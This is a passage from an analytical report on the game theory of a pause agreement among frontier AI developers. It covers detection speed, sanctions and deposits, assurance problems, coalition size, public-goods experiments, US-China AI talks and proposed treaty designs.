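That calculation leaves out any prize for the developer that leads when the race ends, and such a prize may well be large. Suppose there are two developers and the prize is worth 20. They have equal chances of winning it if both hold back or both race, but one that races secretly while the other holds back is sure to win. The prize adds 2 a period to *R* and *P* and 4 to *T*, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and detection after two periods no longer deters cheating. With a prize of 100, the threshold is 0.78, and even detection after one period does not deter it.

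The useful measure of an inspection system for AI developers is how much progress a developer can make by cheating before anyone notices. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research, a month of hidden work yields what two months did before, so inspectors have to detect violations twice as fast to limit cheating to the same amount of progress. Quarterly audits will not deter a developer that believes a three-month lead would be decisive.

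Fear of disaster helps sustain the agreement, so what developers believe about the danger can matter as much as how good the inspectors are. If a developer values a race among all of them at −6 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 4/16, or 0.25, and detection after four periods is again just fast enough.

### Formal models of an AI race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this fear with two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, at a speed from 0 to 1. Its profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms ignore harm to anyone else.

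The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster if both firms race from the point where capability and safety are level. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between these cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

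Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this lag is short enough. With the same discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9, so raising the hazard by half makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. The result supports using embedded evaluators, who can shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. But it assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which real developers do not.

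*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI developers. In its model, each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. The inputs, including a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations.

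With these inputs, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to competition for the prize and the rest to each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it adds. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others also slow down, but by less. Gan also concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because its audits do not reduce the reward for speed.

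The laboratories in Gan's analysis choose a research share once and keep to it, so none can cheat, get caught or retaliate. The figures therefore show how much developers could gain from a common rule, but not whether they would follow it.

### Sanctions

Racing for ever is only one possible answer to a breach, and it harms the members who carry it out. The council has others.

| Sanction | What E loses | Main weakness |
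|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Its vote and certificate | It also frees E from the pause |
| Loss of shared information | Incident reports and test methods | E may miss a warning and endanger everyone |
| Forfeited deposit | A fixed sum, soon after the finding | A rich developer may treat it as a fee |
| Public exposure | Trust among customers, staff and officials | Customers may still prefer the stronger model |
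| Loss of market access | Sales | Only governments and large buyers can impose it |

Expulsion is an odd penalty for breaking a pause, because it releases a member from the pause it wanted to escape. It works better when a member breaks reporting rules but still wants the certificate that comes with membership. Cutting off information does more harm to a small developer that relies on other members' tests than to a leading developer that writes its own.

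A deposit is easier to match to the gain from cheating. When E's effective weight is 0.72 and detection takes four periods, cheating brings E about 10.4 in extra earnings before detection and costs it only 3.8, in present value, from lost later cooperation. A deposit of about 25, or four periods' earnings under the pause, would make up the difference if E forfeits it only while the race continues. If a bank outside the industry holds the money and must pay it out even after the race has ended, about 10 is enough. The other sanctions in the table lose most of their effect once somebody has won.

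The council can publicly expose members who break the agreement at almost no cost, but the effect may fade. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compares groups whose members could fine one another with groups whose members could only express disapproval. Fines reduced earnings in the early rounds, but earnings then rose steadily. Earnings stayed flat under private disapproval and fell under public disapproval. But a company has more to lose from bad publicity than an anonymous participant, especially when it is trying to hire safety researchers.

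Outside backing also seems to help members keep an agreement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares two American industries that police themselves. Observers generally rate the nuclear operators' institute above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a federal regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties.

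### Graduated and permanent penalties

A permanent penalty is a poor choice when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose *d* is 0.9, detection takes one period, and inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of periods. If any report ends the agreement permanently, the agreement is worth about 48 to each member, compared with 60 if inspectors never erred. If a report instead leads to two periods of racing and then a return to restraint, the agreement is worth about 57. Two periods is the shortest penalty that deters cheating in this example.

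Short penalties do not deter violations when detection is slow and the race may end soon. With an effective weight of 0.72 and detection after two periods, even a permanent return to racing barely deters E, and a temporary return would have to last nine periods.

The council could therefore start with a warning and extra inspections for a late incident report, take part of the deposit if it happens again, and reserve the harshest penalties for a secret training run, which is hard to mistake for an accident. Elinor Ostrom found a similar scale of penalties in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, where first offenders often paid very little. *Punishment*, a review of research on people and other animals, notes that defectors in experiments sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment.

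A threat has no effect if E expects the others not to carry it out. Suppose A, B, C and D have said that they will race if E does. If they believe that a race could destroy their companies or kill their customers, they may prefer to keep holding back and bargain with E. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race is believable only in the middle range of danger, where a firm would race if its rival did. Above that range, neither firm needs the threat because each is frightened enough to slow down anyway. The model does not cover the dangerous case in which E thinks the danger is low and the other four think it is high. E will then race, and the others will not race in response.

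Penalties work better when the enforcers don't mind imposing them. If E's deposit goes to the other four members, they gain by collecting it. They might also gain from a false accusation, so someone else should decide whether E broke the agreement. Exclusion from the market can be harder to impose, because a government that relies on E's model for its own defence will hesitate to ban it, and E knows this.

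### Punishment in the laboratory

Experiments on public goods games give some idea of whether people will pay to punish others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute to a project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it brought the group 1.6 tokens but cost the contributor a net 0.6. The students played ten rounds in which they could also pay to reduce one another's earnings and ten in which they could not.

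| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students punished heavily, even though they had to pay to do it. Purely selfish students would never have done so, least of all in the last round, when they had nothing to gain from it later. In the fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. By the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in these groups contributed everything they had.

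Punishment can raise contributions without leaving a group better off, because it takes money from both the punisher and the punished. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, with 7,100 people playing 360 versions of the game that varied 14 features, such as group size, length and whether players could talk. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But efficiency, which measures a group's earnings after the costs of punishment, fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Across settings, the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

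Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games improved the results only if the players could talk, and how much damage a punisher could do per coin spent hardly mattered. For A to E, this suggests spending less effort on the size of the fines and more on agreeing on what counts as a breach. Competition law makes that harder because it gives the five a reason to say as little as possible to one another.

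According to the review, most studies that find a benefit from punishment prevent the punished player from striking back, and there are signs that journals favour positive results. E could strike back at A, for instance by accusing it of a breach or hiring its staff. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found that free riders often punish cooperators. In the ordinary game, such punishment again undermined cooperation. But when the lowest contribution in the group determined the result for everyone, people punished much less and the groups gained substantially. A pause resembles this second game if one careless developer can cause the disaster, and the ordinary game if each developer's restraint removes a little of the risk.

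Students playing for about $34 are very different from companies with boards, investors and lawyers. Anger at a cheat drove much of the students' punishment, but a board may decide that punishing out of anger costs too much.

### Whether developers face an assurance problem

All of this assumes that E would like to race while the others hold back. In an *assurance problem*, or stag hunt, E would rather hold back too if it is sure the others will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance problem, which it calls a trust dilemma, because even the winner could lose control of what it builds. The invented figures below show the difference between the two cases.

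| What E does | What the others do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Hold back | 10 | 4 |
| Races | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Race | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability E assigns to the others holding back. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, E races whatever *p* is. In the assurance problem, E holds back if its expected payoff from doing so, 6*p*, is more than its expected payoff from racing, 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one half. Below that, E races because it fears the others will, even though it doesn't want to beat them.

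Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use the same comparison to identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- *High trust*: each developer thinks it likely that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- *Low exposure*: a developer that cooperates alone loses little.
- *Low advantage*: a developer that cheats alone gains little.
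- *Shared downside*: everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. If the members promise to compensate anyone who holds back alone, so that E gets 1 in the last row instead of 0, E needs a *p* of only one third. Askell and colleagues say repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance problem, because a company that cheats loses later cooperation, but they warn that very rapid progress could make the game more like a single round. They treat cooperation as all or nothing and acknowledge that real companies may disagree about whether someone cheated.

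The heads of two leading laboratories have suggested that their support for a pause depends on assurance that their competitors would pause too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to believe them. It argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe more than its supporters admit and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

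*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the Davos remarks and presents a model in which both games can occur. The model assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing new AI systems rather than from having them. While the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The developers could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma this year and an assurance problem the next.

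Members could face different incentives at the same time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and makes the result depend partly on the gap between them. The state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Assurance can be hard to provide. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each suspect the other will never stop. If trust is low, they race to disaster. With moderate trust, either stopping at once or racing to ruin can be an equilibrium, and with high trust rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm would like to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still. A common start date, with inspectors already in place at every developer, would remove much of the reason to wait.

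### Evidence that would tell the two games apart

Statements such as those at Davos are weak evidence that a developer would stop if the others did, because a developer that planned to cheat would make the same promise in the hope of persuading the others to stop. The failure of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause training for six months, does not settle whether they would stop together either. Felstead explains that no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would have continued even with that confidence.

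Watching whether developers copy one another is not enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

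The players did not choose significantly fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But in the main statistical model, the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers added the analyses behind these last two results after their planned tests found no significant effect. The results suggest that people match a rival's behaviour even when cutting corners has an obvious private reward, so matching alone does not show that they face an assurance problem.

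The best test of whether a developer will keep an agreement to pause is how it acts when it is sure the others have stopped and thinks it could race unnoticed. The council could come close to creating these conditions with a two-week trial pause. Evaluators would confirm every day that the large computing clusters were idle, but would examine the records of smaller projects only afterwards. If a developer had moved its research into those projects, the others would learn, while losing little, that it was willing to break the agreement when it thought no one would notice. Compliance would be weaker evidence, because a developer willing to cheat might wait for a pause that mattered more.

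Developers' attitudes to inspection are also evidence of their motives. A developer that only wants assurance gains from being inspected, since that reassures the others, while one that hopes to cheat wants strict inspection for its rivals and exceptions for itself. The offers by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators are therefore evidence for the assurance view, but weak evidence while the evaluators cannot stop anything. Internal plans would be stronger evidence. If the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown reaches discovery, it might show what each company meant to do with its computers if the others paused.

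Until there is such evidence, the five developers would be wise to design the agreement for a prisoner's dilemma. If they actually face an assurance problem, an honest developer that posts a deposit loses little more than the use of the money, and its rivals' deposits give it another reason to trust them. If the five rely on trust alone and one of them prefers racing, the other four will find out only after it has taken the lead.

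## How many developers and states must take part

Inspections, deposits and penalties work only on developers that have joined the agreement. If A, B, C and D agree to slow down and E never signs, E breaks no promise by racing ahead. E still benefits from the others' restraint, because they are less likely to lose control of a dangerous model, and it may also win some of their customers. Economists call this free riding, and it can keep an agreement small even if every member can be trusted.

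### Why three developers join and two stay out

Suppose a developer loses 8 by holding back, and its restraint makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 to each of the five developers, including itself. If *k* developers hold back, each of them gets 3*k* − 8 and each of the others gets 3*k*.

| Developers holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
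| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 7 | – | 35 |

Three is the smallest number that makes restraint worthwhile for the members, and an agreement of three is also stable. If C left, A and B would do better to abandon the agreement, so C would get 0 instead of 1. If D joined, it would get 4 instead of the 9 it gets by staying out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, who net 1 each, while the two outsiders get 9 each. If all five showed restraint, each would get 7.

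The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. This section uses the simple version from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), in which the number of members is the smallest whole number above the loss from restraint divided by the benefit (here 8/3, or about 2.7).

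Unfortunately, this rule means that fewer developers join when full restraint would benefit each of them more. If restraint cost 14 instead of 8, all five developers would join, but each would gain only 1. If it cost 4, only two would join, although each developer would gain 11 under full restraint.

Barrett gets this result even though he assumes that members always keep their promises. He also points out that companies, unlike states, can have courts enforce lawful contracts between them. Enforcement helps prevent cheating, but no court can make E sign a contract.

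The model does not determine which developers join. If they choose one after another, the first two stay out and leave the other three to form the agreement. Each developer would therefore like to announce early and convincingly that it will not take part.

### A clause that requires all five

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until a set number of parties has joined. If all five developers must join, any one of them can block the agreement by refusing. Developer E gets a payoff of 7 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, because without E nobody holds back. The others face the same choice, so all five join.

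This works only if E believes that the other four would give up. Once E has refused, A to D can keep to the clause and get nothing, or drop it and go ahead without E, which gives them 4 each. If E expects them to go ahead, it will refuse and collect 12. The threat to give up would be believable if restraint cost 13, because the four would then lose 1 each by continuing alone. But full restraint would then be worth only 2 to each developer.

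Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clause requires. He infers that the clause usually helps members coordinate and does little to deter free riders. A clause requiring three parties would help A to E coordinate, since A could sign without fear of having to hold back alone.

Competition can make the stricter clause more believable. The model so far leaves out the sales that members lose to outsiders. Suppose each outsider takes 5 from every member. If E stayed out, the other four would then get −1 each and would not want to continue without it, so E would have to join to get anything. Strong competition may therefore help an all-or-nothing agreement to start. But it also lets a single developer prevent any agreement by refusing for its own reasons, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

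Real treaties are larger than the basic theory predicts. According to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, environmental agreements have 25 members on average. One explanation in the notes is that if a country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. A short agreement discourages investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested expects the others to ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. This hurts the outsider too, so it has a reason to join at once. A to D could similarly sign for six months if E stays out and for three years if it joins. This would be easier to carry out than a threat to abandon restraint entirely, but E would care only if it valued the longer agreement.

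### An experiment on forming institutions

Researchers can test whether people will give up a partial agreement. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute some of them to a common project. Each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another.

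Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would bind its members to contribute everything. The organisation started only if all the willing players then voted for it. Its members shared a cost of 2 points. Non-members could choose how much to contribute.

The incentives were much like those of the five developers. In the 0.4 version, each player kept 20 points if nobody contributed. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned 23.3 and the outsider earned 44. If all four joined, each earned 31.5. Purely selfish players should therefore have approved an organisation of three whenever three were willing.

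| | 0.4 points | 0.65 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest organisation that benefits its members | 3 players | 2 players |
| Organisations started, as a share of attempts | 43% | 61% |
| Share of these that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval rate when three players were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Approval rate when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option to organise | 10.6 | 14.1 |
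| Average contribution in groups without the option | 5.0 | 12.4 |

When only three of the four players were willing to join, they usually rejected an organisation that would have made them better off. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this largely to fairness, since members did not want to contribute while the fourth player benefited without contributing. Staying out was therefore risky, because the others might reject the organisation. In the last five rounds of the 0.4 version, groups approved 94% of the organisations that all four players were willing to join.

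The same attitude left many groups with no organisation when three players could have gained by forming one. The option to organise roughly doubled contributions in the 0.4 version, but the increase in the other version was not statistically significant. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm report a less encouraging result in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Few players in their experiment joined when the rules made members act fully in their common interest.

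A company's board might be less willing than these players to give up a gain just because someone else gains more. But it would worry about losing customers to a company that stayed out, which gives it a commercial reason to insist that everyone join. The players also had 20 rounds in which to learn, whereas five companies that fail to agree once may not get a second chance before the next generation of models.

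### Payments and market access

Members can pay outsiders to join. If A to D are already holding back, joining lowers E's payoff from 12 to 7 but raises each of theirs from 4 to 7, a total gain of 12. They could pay E 6 between them, which would leave E with 13 instead of 12 and each of them with 5.5 instead of 4.

A would then notice that E got 13 by holding out while A got 5.5 by joining early. Next time, everybody would wait for an offer. Paying a rival cash to hold back its product would also look very bad in an antitrust case. Members would do better to offer testing equipment, or computing power for safety research, on the same terms to everyone who joins by a fixed date.

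The alternative is to penalize staying out. If E would lose more than 5 when members close their markets to it, it does better to join. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, and notes that the Kyoto climate agreement had no equivalent. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum of Chinese and Western scientists, suggested something similar for AI in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which mentions making market access conditional on compliance with global standards.

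But only governments and large buyers can close a market, and E will take the threat seriously only if it thinks they would give up its model.

### The likely outsiders

Meta is probably the easiest of the likely outsiders to bring in. It signed the undemanding White House accord in September, although Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed an industry standards body. If Meta's customers began to ask for SAFA's certificate, it would lose sales by staying out. Congress could also bind it by law.

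Developers that publish their models' weights are harder to attract to an agreement. They earn less from selling access, so a certificate is worth less to them, although the cloud companies that host their models may want one. Their joining late also achieves less, because they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Open models can also reduce the value of everyone else's restraint, much as Kimi K2.7 limited the effect of withdrawing Fable 5. If easily available open models halve the benefit of each developer's restraint, from 3 to 1.5, no agreement is worthwhile, because even when all five developers hold back, each gains 7.5 but gives up 8. The developers of the strongest open models may therefore matter more to an agreement than one would expect from their revenue.

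Chinese developers, several of which also publish weights, are beyond the reach of American law and most American buyers, but they do have some rules at home. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that a Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ operations, close to the level in South Korea's AI law and in an American draft bill. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. Common testing therefore looks possible, but a pause is much harder because a company that is behind has little reason to agree to stop.

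### Amodei's China dilemma

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. His partial answer was to deny them advanced chips and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

His September plan follows the same reasoning. The lead over China limits how long American developers can slow down by themselves, and a longer slowdown needs China's cooperation.

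Chip controls help with the short slowdown by extending the American lead, but they complicate the long one by giving Chinese leaders reason to suspect that any safety agreement is another attempt to hold their country back. Relaxing the controls is one of the few things the United States could offer in return for inspections, but doing so would reduce the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

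### What Washington and Beijing have said

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

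Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but also that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

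The most specific promise came from a spoken remark by Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described it in December, said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

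None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other. The safety channel is still worth having because a quick warning about an escaped agent would help both countries and burden neither much. According to GCSP's commentary, Bessent also said in May that the two governments would work on a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such modest measures fit Barrett's theory rather well, since rivals can agree most easily when an agreement requires little restraint.

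### Two treaty designs

A treaty could go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing proposals and sets out a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, would jointly set a computing-power threshold for training. They would examine every model above it, including military ones, periodically during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use, and states would track sales of AI chips.

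*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set safeguards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that would forbid its members to export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

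| | Conditional safety treaty | Agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Has to include the United States and China | Probably American allies first, without China |
| What is central | The threshold, and the judgment that a risk is unacceptable | Safeguards, monitoring and the sharing of benefits |
| What stays national | Enforcement, including the order to pause | Regulation of developers |
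| How it treats non-members | No fixed penalty; shared benefits and trade limits could draw them in | No large imports of the newest chips until they comply |

The conditional treaty would cover the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, so neither would have to fear that the other will use a pause to get ahead. But either country can prevent the treaty by staying out. The treaty also depends on institutes that answer to rival governments, and the proposal does not specify whose view would prevail if the American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese one disagreed.

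Belfield's plan can begin without China's consent. It mainly requires the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. New chips replace old ones so quickly that a country cannot rely on a stockpile. Joining also gives a country access to chips, which members can deny to outsiders, unlike the safety that comes from restraint.

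Belfield acknowledges that his plan encourages smuggling, training methods that need less computing power, and rival chip industries. Countries without access may resent a two-class system, as many already resent the one for nuclear weapons. The plan could also antagonise China. He answers that existing export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

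That answer is reasonable, but Belfield wrote in 2024 and assumed that the best models would continue to need vast amounts of computing power. Moonshot came close to the best American models in July 2026 despite years of export controls. Denying chips to a determined country evidently does not keep its developers far behind. The plan could also be slow. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

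### Whether a small club should go first

Advocates of starting small usually argue that waiting for everyone to join would take too long. GCSP's commentary points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures and then expanded. For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. Far fewer companies than that build frontier AI. In the model, three members raise the total benefit from 0 to 21. Starting with a small group would also let its members learn how to run inspections before more join.

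The main objection is that the first developers to join are likely to be those most worried about the danger, and they could lose their lead to less cautious ones. Suppose A is four months ahead of E and pauses for six. E then leads by two months, and a company that saw no need to pause makes the next decision about a dangerous AI model. E may also use the time to hire A's staff and win A's customers, which would make it hard for A to regain the lead. The model leaves out this risk because it gives every developer's restraint the same value, however careless the outsiders are.

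The objection applies mainly to a long pause and is weak against most other duties. E gains hardly any lead if A, B and C report incidents to one another, run common tests or protect their models from theft, so three members are enough to start these. A pause by a small club is also defensible if it is shorter than the club's lead over the most capable outsider. A longer pause should wait until nearly everyone near the frontier has joined.

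The founding agreement could therefore set a separate participation requirement for each duty, and measure participation by computing power as well as by the number of members. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect only after at least eleven parties had joined that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Suppose A has 40% of the computing power used for frontier training, B has 25%, C has 15%, and D and E have 10% each. Three members could then hold 80% of it (A, B and C) or only 35% (C, D and E). If a long pause required 90%, it could start if D or E stayed out, but not if both did.

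The percentages should include developers abroad. If Chinese companies have more than a tenth of the world's frontier computing power, A to E cannot reach 90% by themselves, and a long pause would first require an agreement between the United States and China.
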